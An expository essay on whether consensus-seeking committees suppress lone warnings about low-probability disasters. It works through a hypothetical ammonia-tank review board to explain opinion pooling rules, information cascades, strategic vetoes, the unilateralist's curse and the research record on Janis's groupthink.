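# Whether Consensus-Seeking Deliberation Buries Minority Warnings About Rare Catastrophes

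## What it means for a group to bury a warning

Many committees, boards and public assemblies decide by consensus-seeking deliberation, which is discussion that aims for, or ends only with, a position that all or nearly all members accept. Some democratic theorists rank it above voting because people who must win everyone over have to offer reasons. A long-standing worry is that it may bury minority warnings, which are claims by one or a few members that a course of action carries a serious danger the rest think negligible. This worry is greatest for tail risks, outcomes of low probability and very large harm, because a member who fears one can rarely prove the danger before the event. Psychologists have studied the problem since Irving Janis wrote about "groupthink" in the early 1970s, and it also arises in the public consultations that companies and governments have held on artificial intelligence.

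In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers meet to approve the start-up of a new ammonia tank beside a town. Nine are satisfied after reading the file, and each privately puts the chance of a catastrophic leak in the first year at about one in 10,000. The tenth, a welding specialist, has seen photographs of one seam and puts the chance at one in ten. The board's custom is to talk until everyone can sign the same recommendation. After two hours, all ten sign a recommendation to start the tank.

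### Four points of loss

The specialist may never have voiced her fear. In committees of the German federal states, the chair often closes an item with a phrase such as "I take it we all agree on that", and the proposal passes if nobody openly objects. Pritzlaff-Scheele (2017), in *Between "Apparent Unanimity" and Majority Vote*, studied recordings of such meetings and noted that a silent member may agree, may dislike part of the proposal but think an objection not worth the trouble, or may feel pressure from the room. Because evidence of hidden disagreement is hard to find in real committees, the project added 50 group experiments with 210 participants. Some groups of five that had to decide unanimously settled parts of the question by majority vote and still regarded the whole result as unanimous.

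The specialist may also have spoken without the group using what she said. In *Deliberation and Group Disagreement*, Broncano-Berrocal and Carter separate the evidence that members share from "social evidence", the number of people who hold each view. They imagine a member who presents conclusive evidence to 999 colleagues, all of whom reply only that they disagree. Many epistemologists think the lone member should then become less confident. On the tank board, nine members sincerely saying they were comfortable could outweigh the photographs, even though none of the nine had looked at the seam. The weight the headcount deserves depends on how the members formed their opinions. Nine separate inspections of the weld would be a good reason to doubt the specialist, but if all nine members had only read the same summary, their opinions should count for little more than one.

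The board may also have understood her and overruled her without giving reasons. The chair thanks her, says that everyone else is satisfied, and passes the form around. Nobody has stated the board's reasoning, so she cannot correct a mistake in it.

Finally, a group may leave a warning out of its report even though some members still stand by it when the meeting ends. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, gives an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The scientists who compiled its Fourth Assessment Report could not agree how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left the ice-sheet data out, although they had not found that the ice would add nothing. Their projection fell well below later observations. Dang also describes the consensus panels that the US National Institutes of Health convened on disputed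 medical questions from 1977 to 2013. The panels could publish minority reports, but did so only three times while producing more than 160 consensus reports. Readers of the finished reports cannot tell whether the members nearly always agreed or smoothed over their differences.

### Burying and rejecting

A group buries a warning when it loses the warning at any of these points without answering it on its merits. A group can go ahead against the warner's advice without burying the warning. Suppose a colleague had used an ultrasonic scan of the seam to show that the mark in the photographs was harmless surface slag, asked the specialist whether anything else worried her, and recorded the exchange in the report. The board would then have rejected her warning rather than buried it, even if she remained unconvinced.

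The philosopher of science Helen Longino proposed four conditions for productive criticism, which help define what counts as an answer on the merits. *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, by King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, sets out and examines them. First, the community must have a recognised forum for criticism. Second, it must show "uptake", meaning that it does more than tolerate dissent and changes its beliefs over time in response. Third, critics and defenders must appeal to public standards. Fourth, members must have a tempered equality of intellectual authority, so that arguments do not win because of the rank of whoever makes them.

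Longino wrote these conditions for scientific communities, so the uptake condition needs adjusting for a board that meets once. Such a board can take a warning seriously and still keep its view. The workable test is whether someone addressed the grounds of the warning by standards the warner could also accept. A fair hearing also does not require a group to consider every view, and Longino denies that "every alternative view is equally deserving of attention".

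King and colleagues add an easily overlooked failure they call misidentified dissent, in which a group frames a dispute as a clash of positions before finding out what kind of disagreement lies behind it. The welding specialist might think a leak is more likely than her colleagues do. Or she might accept their odds but believe that no ammonia business justifies imposing that risk on a town. The scan addresses only the first objection, because it bears on how likely a leak is and not on whether the risk is justified.

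For rare dangers, we can't tell whether a board buried a warning by looking at what happened to the tank. A safe first year had a probability of 0.9 if the specialist was right and 0.9999 if her colleagues were, so by Bayes' rule an onlooker who began undecided between the two estimates should become only slightly less confident in hers, going from 50 percent to about 47. It would take 29 safe tank-years of the same kind for the odds on her estimate to fall to 1 to 20, and more than 3,300 if she had put the risk at one in a thousand. A leak would be far stronger evidence, multiplying the odds on her original estimate by 1,000, but it still wouldn't show whether the board had buried her warning, because a board can reject a true warning after a fair hearing, on the best evidence available, and can also bury a groundless one.

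People still judge decisions by their results. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 participants a story about a man with heart disease and a bypass operation that kills 8 percent of patients. In some versions the physician decided to go ahead, in others the patient did, and about half the participants learned that the operation had failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the risk at the time of the decision was the same. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated decisions lower after a failure.

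Good luck misleads organisations in a similar way. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers treat a near miss, an event in which chance helped avert failure, as a success and feel safer afterwards. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes related research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, according to which people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. If the board overrules its specialist twice and nothing leaks, she will probably have less credibility at the third meeting, though she may have been right both times.

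### Misses, false alarms and the default

A group can ignore a real danger, which is a miss, or heed a warning about a danger that does not exist, which is a false alarm. Which error matters more depends on the loss each would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the seam is defective, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Halting the start-up is the better choice when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the loss from a miss would be 999 times the loss from a needless delay, the board should halt at any probability above one in a thousand. The specialist's estimate is well above that threshold and her colleagues' is well below it, so the right decision depends on whose estimate is closer to the truth.

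The two errors also affect how many votes should trigger action. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority of fairly reliable voters will usually be right. The theorem implicitly assumes that voters are equally accurate whether or not the danger is real. Without that assumption, a large group does best with a threshold between its members' false-alarm rate and the rate at which they detect real dangers, and that threshold may be well under half the votes.

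Suppose a board has ten reviewers. Working alone, each would spot a real defect 30% of the time and would see a defect in a sound tank 5% of the time.

| Votes needed to halt | Real defects caught | False alarms on sound tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Six of ten | 5% | almost none |
| Two of ten | 85% | 9% |
| One of ten | 97% | 40% |

A simple majority is nearly useless here, and a rule that heeds even a single reviewer's warning would stop two in five sound tanks. These figures hold only if the reviewers judge independently, which they no longer do once they start talking. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* tested stricter thresholds in groups of five or seven, whose members each looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it held a signal. The groups performed best under a simple majority and worse as the rule required more votes.

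For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, meaning cases of regulation against a danger that did not exist. They confirmed four: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. Most of the others proved to be real risks, unsettled questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or trade-offs between one risk and another. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. It would be a stretch to apply that conclusion to committees, because groundless warnings that a committee rightly set aside lead to no regulation and so never appear on such a list. False alarms can also cause deaths, as the swine flu measures did.

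The specialist's power also depends on the default, which is what happens if the group fails to agree. If the tank stays shut until all ten reviewers sign, she holds a veto, and consensus gives her more power than any vote would. If the tank is already running and the board must agree to close it, she has almost no power. However, members who can enforce the status quo alone may feel less need to share what they know, according to Kellogg Insight's report on a theoretical study by Austen-Smith and Feddersen.

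The default when members cannot agree differs among the bodies that supply most of the real-world evidence. An engineering review board is a group of specialists who examine a design or operation and advise whether it should proceed. If they cannot agree, a manager usually decides. An expert panel is a group of researchers who assess the evidence on a question and publish joint conclusions. They often say nothing on a disputed point, as with the ice sheets. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, selected by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations. A proposal without enough support drops out, and existing policy continues. An alignment assembly is a public consultation, usually online, meant to shape the behaviour or governance of AI systems. If a concern does not attract wide agreement there, the developer is generally free to carry on as planned.

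### The comparison a fair test needs

Finding a hundred boards that sought consensus and buried warnings would not show that consensus-seeking was at fault, because boards that vote might bury just as many. So might a formula that averages private estimates, since such formulas differ greatly in how they treat one high number. To isolate the effect of consensus-seeking, researchers would have to give comparable groups the same information, ask some to reach agreement and others to vote, average the private estimates of a third set, and perhaps give the information to a single decision-maker. They would need to record what each member believed before anyone spoke, or they would miss warnings that nobody voiced. They would also have to count both missed dangers and false alarms. Consensus-seeking would be at fault if the consensus groups missed more real dangers without raising fewer false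 alarms.

Comparisons of majority and unanimity rules have produced mixed results. Puca, Saral and Sepe compared simple majority with two forms of unanimity, in theory and in experiments. The rules performed similarly when communication was free. When it was costly, a consensus rule often performed best because it led members to communicate more. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* acknowledges that earlier studies found unanimity poor at pooling information, but identifies a condition that can reverse this result. When members face personal consequences for their own votes, majority rule tempts them to leave the responsibility to others, while unanimity spreads it equally. BYU News describes research by Chris Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg in which women spoke for less than their share of the time under majority rule. The gap disappeared under unanimity, and women who were outnumbered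 by men gained the most. More speaking time does not ensure that a group will heed a warning, but members need a chance to speak before they can give one.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) compares debate with averaging. Participants made estimates alone, then debated in groups to reach a consensus figure. The researchers checked the consensus figures against seven rules for combining the initial estimates, three of which play down outliers. None of the rules explained the consensus figures well, and participants reported sharing arguments. This is mildly encouraging for the lone dissenter, though the researchers caution that the mismatch does not prove that argument produced the consensus figures.

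Other kinds of evidence meet this standard to different degrees. Formal models meet it because a theorist can hold the information fixed and change only the rule, but they leave out people's fear of looking foolish. Laboratory experiments can meet it with real people, though the stakes are small. Organisers of forecasting tournaments can score individuals, teams and averaging formulas on the same questions, but once-a-century events give them almost nothing to score. Trials of techniques for drawing out dissent usually compare one style of discussion with another, so they can show how to improve a meeting without showing whether a vote would have worked better.

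Accident inquiries offer no such comparison. Investigators of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger could reconstruct how managers overruled engineers, but they studied only one decision, and they studied it because it ended in disaster. If a hundred boards each overruled a correct warning of a one-in-ten chance of a leak, about ten leaks would follow. Inquiries would study those ten cases but not the other ninety, nor any case in which a board dismissed a groundless fear.

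Expert panels and citizens' assemblies normally deliberate once, under one set of rules, so nobody learns what the same members would have concluded by secret ballot on the first morning. Surveys of members before and after deliberation can show whether concern about a danger rose or fell, but not whether argument or conformity caused the change. Online alignment assemblies can provide better evidence if the platform stores each participant's votes. A researcher can then recount the votes under a different rule and see which warnings reappear, although this cannot recover warnings that nobody typed in.

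## How rules for combining judgements treat one high estimate

Suppose the tank board's estimates lie a little closer together. Nine members put the chance of a catastrophic leak at 0.1%, and the welding specialist puts it at 10%. The board can order a new weld, which would cost $5 million and remove the danger. A leak would cost $1 billion, so the weld is worth buying if the probability of a leak is above 0.5%, where the expected loss exceeds $5 million. Nine estimates are below that threshold and one is far above it, so the decision depends on how the board combines them.

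### Three averages and a product

Opinion pooling uses a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one. The simplest formula is the median, which for ten estimates is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth when they are ranked by size. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by ten, which here gives (9 × 0.001 + 0.1)/10 = 0.0109. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability.

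| Rule | Board's estimate | Orders the weld? | Members at 10% needed before it would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | No | 5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% | No | 4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.09% | Yes | 1 |

Only the arithmetic mean lets the specialist change the outcome alone, and any estimate above 4.1% would be enough. With the geometric mean she would have to be 99.99% sure of a leak, and with the median even complete certainty would make no difference.

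Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right formula depends on the evidence behind the numbers. Geometric pooling suits a group whose members have the same evidence but interpret it differently. Its main attraction is that new evidence has the same effect whether members take it into account before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Suppose a pressure test gives a reading that is ten times as likely from a defective tank as from a sound one. If the board averages its estimates and then updates on the reading, it arrives at 9.9%. If each member updates first, the average is 6.2%. Someone who controlled when the result came out could therefore change the board's figure. The geometric mean gives 1.6% in either order.

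If members hold different evidence, Dietrich and List recommend combining their estimates by multiplication. The group starts from the prior odds, which everyone accepted before looking at any evidence. It divides each member's present odds by the prior odds to find how far that member's own evidence moved them, then multiplies the prior odds by all of these ratios. The resulting estimate can be more extreme than any member's. For example, if several climate experts start from a much lower probability and each reach 90% on separate evidence, the group should end up above 90%.

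On the tank board, the result of multiplying depends almost entirely on where the nine low estimates came from. If the nine have read only the manufacturer's file, which gives 0.1%, they add no evidence of their own. Only the specialist has moved from that figure, so the board should adopt her 10%. If instead everyone started at 1%, and each of the nine came down to 0.1% after a separate inspection of the seam, multiplying gives a risk of about one in ten billion. The ten estimates are identical in the two cases, so a board that collects only numbers can't tell which case it is in. Dietrich and List add that multiplying goes wrong when private evidence overlaps, as it would if the nine inspectors had all used the same faulty gauge.

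Dietrich and List defend the arithmetic mean as a fair way to give members a say, not as a way to reach the truth. But it can also be read naturally as a judgement about evidence. If an outsider believes that exactly one of the ten members has the right figure and has no idea which, the outsider's probability of a leak is the arithmetic mean of their figures. Unequal weights allow for a member who may be better informed, and even a one-in-twenty chance that the specialist has the right figure is enough to justify ordering the weld. The drawback is that a member who simply wants a new weld can get one by writing down 5%.

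The median resists both that kind of exaggeration and misplaced decimal points. Using it amounts to a majority vote, since the median lies above 0.5% when most members' estimates do. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022) point out in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* that voting gives too much weight to evidence many members hold, because it affects many votes, while a member with much stronger evidence still has only one vote. They add that voting can miss a conclusion that follows only from combining two members' facts.

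### Consensus gives the decision to one extreme

Under a consensus rule, the outcome depends on the default and on one extreme estimate, not on the average. If the tank stays shut down unless all ten members agree to start it, the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the specialist's 10% stops the start-up. If the tank keeps running unless all ten agree to shut it down, the lowest estimate determines the outcome, so the tank would stay on even if nine members put the risk at 10% and one put it at 0.1%. A warning faces the same difficulty wherever every side must agree with it before anyone acts. One example is the score that Polis, an online consultation platform, uses to rank statements by their support across all opinion groups.

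Either default leads to mistakes. If *n* members can each veto a project, and each wrongly objects to a fraction *f* of safe ones, the group will stop 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of the safe projects. With *f* at 5%, this gives the 40% in the earlier table for ten members, and 64% for twenty. For ten members to stop only 5% of safe projects, each could wrongly object to only one in 200. If everyone must agree to stop a project, the same arithmetic makes the group miss real dangers. Ten members who would each recognise a real danger 90% of the time will all recognise it only 35% of the time.

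A 40% rate of needless stops can be reasonable if a needless stop does far less harm than a disaster. For the reviewers in that table, with a loss of 5 for a needless stop and 1,000 for a disaster, letting a single vote halt a project is better than requiring two only if more than about one project in 77 is really dangerous. If dangerous projects are rarer than that, requiring a second vote seems sensible. But if only the specialist has the photographs, she will have to persuade someone else to get that second vote.

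### Agreement that spreads without evidence

The rules discussed so far combine fixed estimates, but in a meeting members hear one another first. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how a warning can then be lost even when everyone is rational and there is no fear or social pressure. In its model, people choose in turn, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why. A chair who goes round the table asking "start or hold?" creates much the same situation.

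Suppose each member has one private sign of whether the tank is sound, and the sign is right 70% of the time. At the outset a sound tank and a defective one are equally likely. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol, and on the tank board the steps would go like this:

1. Ann has only her own sign to go on. It is good, so she says "start".
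2. Bob can tell from her answer that her sign was good. If his is good too, he says "start". If his is bad, the two signs cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also says "start".
3. Carol knows that Ann's sign was good and that Bob's probably was. Even if her own sign is bad, the balance of evidence favours starting, so she says "start".
4. Carol would have given this answer whatever she had seen, so Dan learns nothing from it. He is in exactly her position and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

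From Carol onwards, the board is in an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own information. The tenth member hears nine people say "start". Nine independent good signs would put the odds on a sound tank at about 2,000 to 1, but these nine answers justify only 3 to 1. By the formula in the 1992 paper, a board of ten falls into a cascade on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. If the ten had shared their signs and gone with the majority, tossing a coin to break a tie, they would have been wrong about 10% of the time.

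In the model, the specialist is more likely to speak up than colleagues with milder doubts. Odds of 3 to 1 are weak, and her photographs strongly suggest a defect, so she should speak up and break the cascade. Colleagues with modest doubts stay quiet, although several of those doubts together might have amounted to a serious warning. The specialist would also stay quiet if she mistook nine repeated opinions for nine independent inspections.

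Cascades form because people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. When Bikhchandani and colleagues let everyone see the signs as well, evidence accumulates and the group eventually settles on the right answer. A board whose members explain what they have seen is closer to that version than one whose members only announce a position. Because so little evidence supports a cascade, a small piece of new public information can reverse it. The 2021 survey cites a study of kidney transplants in which patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

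### Why a rational member might not use a veto

A veto protects a minority warning only if its holder is willing to use it. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published an analysis of juries that gives a rational juror a reason not to veto. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies their reasoning to scientists who could each publish a risky paper, and its formulas apply equally well to a board whose members each hold a veto.

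Suppose fifteen members each privately see a sign of danger or safety that is right 75% of the time. Danger and safety are equally likely, a miss is as bad as a false alarm, any member can veto the project, and members can't confer. If a member sees a bad sign, her veto matters only if nobody else vetoes, so she considers only that case. If the other fourteen are all letting the project through, they presumably saw good signs, which together easily outweigh her bad one, so she doesn't veto. But the others can reason the same way, and if they would let the project through whatever they saw, she learns nothing from their decisions and should trust her own sign.

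This back-and-forth reasoning stops only when each alarmed member uses the veto at random, about 15% of the time for these numbers, according to the post. The board then approves 18% of dangerous projects and blocks 43% of safe ones. The same fifteen people deciding by majority vote would make each of these mistakes less than 2% of the time.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* summarises findings from models in which jurors vote strategically. The models predict that unanimity, a rule meant to protect the innocent, leads to more convictions of innocent people and more acquittals of guilty ones than many other rules, including simple majority.

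Fear of a catastrophe should make members quicker to object, but it overcomes this reticence only in small groups. If a 0.5% chance of danger is enough to justify a halt, and the signs are again 75% accurate with even starting odds, every alarmed member of a board of six should use the veto. On a board of seven, an alarmed member who takes her colleagues' silence as evidence of safety puts the chance of danger at about 0.4%, so she has reason to hold back.

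The model's weak point is that it bans talking. A member who can say "I saw a crack; did anyone else look?" doesn't need to guess what silence means. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and the possibility of a mistrial to the jury model, and defends unanimity on that basis. Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports that Feddersen thought unanimity encourages discussion less than some people had supposed. By contrast, in experiments by Puca, Saral and Sepe, consensus rules often did best when communication was costly. There is some evidence that people reason strategically in this setting. The LessWrong post cites a laboratory study from 2000 in which individual jurors behaved as the theory predicted, although the theory was worse at predicting the verdicts of whole juries.

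### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the best reason for a group to distrust its most alarmed member, although it is mainly about the danger posed by the boldest member. In its opening example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

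A group can launch a harmful project even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. Suppose each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. The project is then launched whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person would wrongly launch the project 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person launches it rises to about half with four people and 82% with ten. Similarly, the winner of an auction is the bidder with the highest estimate of what the item is worth, and has often paid too much.

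The model applies equally well in reverse, when any one person can block something that needs everyone's participation. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld if everything weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. A reviewer with a veto is in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues advise would-be blockers to re-estimate the value of proceeding on the assumption that they are the most pessimistic person in the group and that everyone else wants to proceed. If that is too demanding, they suggest deferring to a majority vote, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought."

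By the paper's definition, the unilateralist's curse does not apply to a specialist who can warn the board but cannot stop the tank. The curse arises only where one person can act or block action regardless of what the others think, and her warning leaves the decision with the board. The paper's first remedy is for people to share their data and reasoning, which she does by speaking. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, makes the same distinction in advising people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

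Speaking can be a form of acting, as it was for the scientist at the conference, who only talked. Bostrom and colleagues note that disclosure may itself be the step in dispute, and a reviewer who takes her fears to a newspaper may close the plant without any vote. A warning inside the room can also work as a veto if the board's procedure allows it. Under the arithmetic mean, any member who says 5% gets the new weld, so the most alarmed of the ten members decides and the unilateralist's curse applies in full.

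Listeners should also discount the highest estimate somewhat because it comes from the most worried person present. Among ten independent and equally good estimates, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, even if the person who gave it is honest. This discount makes sense if the estimates differ from the truth only by chance. It is poorly suited to the tank board, where nine of the estimates coincide and the tenth is a hundred times higher. A gap that large suggests that the specialist has either seen something the others haven't or misread what she saw. The board can find out which by looking at the photographs, but not by applying a formula to discount her estimate.

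Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often keep the curse in check. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if computer screening flags possible side effects, because drug development has many later stages for catching them. The same reasoning favours passing on a warning when later checks can catch a false one. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for tail risks, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future artificial intelligence as an example that combines all three. Because there is little data on rare disasters, people must rely on models, and their estimates differ more. These wider differences make the boldest member more dangerous and the most frightened member a less reliable guide.

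Bostrom and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept silent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also concede that if a group already leans against independent action, more deference will make matters worse. A board would therefore need to know whether its dissenters already defer too often before telling a lone dissenter to defer.

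### What the models take as given

All of these models assume that members share the same goal and that a member loses nothing by speaking. They therefore leave out the motive to stay silent that a specialist has when she expects the plant manager to remember her objection at promotion time. The cascade and jury examples also assume that danger and safety are equally likely at the start and that each member's evidence is equally reliable. Rare catastrophes fit neither assumption, because they are improbable from the start and one person may hold nearly all the evidence of the danger.

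The pooling formulas use people's estimates as given, which is risky when those estimates are near zero. Few reviewers could explain why they wrote 0.1% rather than 0.01%. If the nine had written the smaller figure, the arithmetic mean would barely have moved, from 1.09% to 1.01%, while the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.16% to 0.02%. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on a distinction that people may be unable to make, while the arithmetic mean depends heavily on how high an estimate a single member is willing to give. Records of past forecasts, such as those from forecasting tournaments, could show which weakness reduces accuracy more on everyday questions, but they contain very few catastrophes.

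Dietrich and Spiekermann come closest to modelling a discussion. In their model, each member has some chance of sharing each piece of evidence, and each listener has some chance of absorbing it. They simulated groups of nine with five pieces of evidence, running each set-up 100,000 times. Discussion always made the majority more accurate when everyone shared a good deal, everyone participated equally and every piece of evidence was equally easy to pass on. They also found five patterns in which discussion made the majority less accurate. In each, discussion increased the imbalance between evidence that many members held and evidence that few did, so the widespread evidence had even more influence on the vote.

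A welding specialist's reading of a photograph may well be harder to pass on than a summary everyone has read. The model can include this difference, but its users must supply the probabilities, which can represent shyness, stubbornness, poor explanation or deliberate silence. Researchers would have to observe real groups to learn how often a lone member with bad news speaks and how often colleagues take it in.

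## Groupthink research and how far it has been confirmed

The best-known explanation of why a member with bad news stays silent, or speaks without effect, comes from *Groupthink*, Janis's study of American foreign policy. Janis used the word for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. He proposed a specific causal chain, which *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reproduces in full, although people now apply the term to almost any bad group decision.

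| Stage | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A cohesive group; insulation from outsiders; a leader who pushes a preferred answer; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and ideology; high stress with little hope of a better answer than the leader's; low self-esteem, for example after recent failures |
| Tendency | Members seek concurrence |
| Symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's morality; rationalising away of warnings; stereotypes of outsiders; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards" who keep bad news from the group |
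| Defective process | Too few alternatives and objectives considered; no second look at preferred or rejected options; poor search for information; biased use of it; no contingency plans |
| Outcome | Low probability of success |

Janis thought that groupthink required cohesion, roughly the members' attachment to one another and to the group, but that cohesion alone was not enough. The other conditions in his theory made groupthink more likely in a cohesive group.

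### The cases behind the theory

Janis based the theory on four disasters: the failure to prepare for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the decision to carry the Korean War into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and the escalation of the Vietnam War in the mid-1960s. He later added the Watergate cover-up. For contrast, he studied two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

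Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, members of Kennedy's circle withheld, discouraged or passed over objections to the plan. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, set out strong objections in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in the meetings. Senator William Fulbright stated his misgivings when invited to, but Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger that he might be right but that the president had decided, and added, "Don't push it any further." Secretary of State Dean Rusk never told the group that three officials outside it strongly objected.

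Janis's most informative comparison is between the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis, because Kennedy used almost the same advisers in both but changed how they worked. The comparison counts against Janis's emphasis on cohesion, since the advisers were presumably about as close-knit the second time. But the humiliating failure at the Bay of Pigs might have made them more careful under any procedure.

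### Rereading the same history

Philip Tetlock ran an early quantitative test in 1979. He coded public statements by the leaders involved in Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and compared them with statements from the two successes. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that speakers in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more, but were no more hostile to their opponents. Two of the three predictions Tetlock drew from the theory therefore held. However, public statements are weak evidence about private meetings, since a leader may simplify in a speech what the advisers argued over for days.

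In 1989, Clark McCauley used Janis's descriptions to check which conditions for groupthink each case met. He split the missile crisis into a hasty first decision to respond with force, which he classed as groupthink, and the careful later choice of a naval blockade. By Aldag and Fuller's account, all eight decisions came from cohesive groups under external threat, so neither condition could explain why some went wrong. Of the other six conditions McCauley examined, the six groupthink decisions met 21 of a possible 36, and the two sound decisions met 5 of 12. Without Watergate, the groupthink decisions met exactly half. The best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promoted a solution, and members with similar backgrounds.

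Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested the link between defective decision-making and bad outcomes on a larger sample. They scored presidential decision-making in 19 crises for seven defects, and outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with more defects tended to turn out worse for US interests and to increase international conflict. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that they had used incomplete sources for the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented case in the sample. Hindsight may also have biased the scoring, because historians know how each crisis ended.

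*Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996) extended the work on the 19 crises to the conditions thought to produce groupthink. Partisan leadership and the lack of a methodical procedure were associated with faulty decision-making, while similarity among members and recent failure were not. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with 21 experts judging the outcomes. Stress and time pressure mattered very little, but the group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcome.

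Esser considers a 1992 study by Tetlock and four colleagues the most rigorous of the historical tests. Working from published histories, they used a Q sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. They compared each group's profile with ideal profiles of groupthink and of vigilant decision-making. The results supported Janis's classification of his seven cases, and Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fit the groupthink profile. The American missions to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and the hostages in Iran, which Janis had suspected of groupthink, did not. In a statistical model of Janis's whole causal chain, concurrence-seeking was strongly linked to faults of structure and procedure, but only weakly to cohesion and a stressful situation. However, all ten episodes came from Janis's books. Aldag and Fuller object more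 broadly that groupthink research, like accident inquiries, concentrates on failures.

### Silence or sincere agreement

Janis thought that victims of groupthink suppress their doubts unintentionally, because they have absorbed the group's norms and not because they fear punishment. McCauley called this internalisation, or private acceptance, as opposed to compliance, in which members agree in public but keep their doubts. He found signs of compliance in two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. Schlesinger is a clear example of compliance, because his memorandum records the doubts he held while saying little.

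The way to recover a buried warning depends on whether the dissenter hid her doubts or was persuaded to drop them. If the welding specialist signs the tank board's recommendation while still expecting a leak, a secret ballot after the meeting would reveal her fear. If two hours of friendly reassurance have persuaded her, the ballot would show no concerns among the ten reviewers, and only a record of her opinion from before the meeting would show that she once had one.

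Compliance and internalisation can both occur in one group. In an experiment by Carrie Leana that Esser reviews, groups with a directive leader tended to adopt the leader's solution, but their members agreed with it less in private than members of other groups did. In *Do groupthink symptoms reflect a single social influence process?*, one of the few tests since 2015, some members of decision-making groups showed compliance and others internalisation. Minority and majority members also reported different levels of pressure to comply, so a chair who sides with the majority is badly placed to judge how much pressure a dissenter feels.

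### Close-knit groups in the laboratory

Experimenters have created cohesion by putting friends together, telling strangers that they would get on, or offering a prize to the best group. Several found that it had no effect. In Leana's experiment, students who had worked together for 15 weeks withheld less information than strangers did, and two other studies also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Esser cites a meta-analysis of nine experiments that found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, although there was some sign that cohesion did harm in large groups held together by personal liking. A specialist who knows her fellow reviewers well may find it easier to warn them of a danger.

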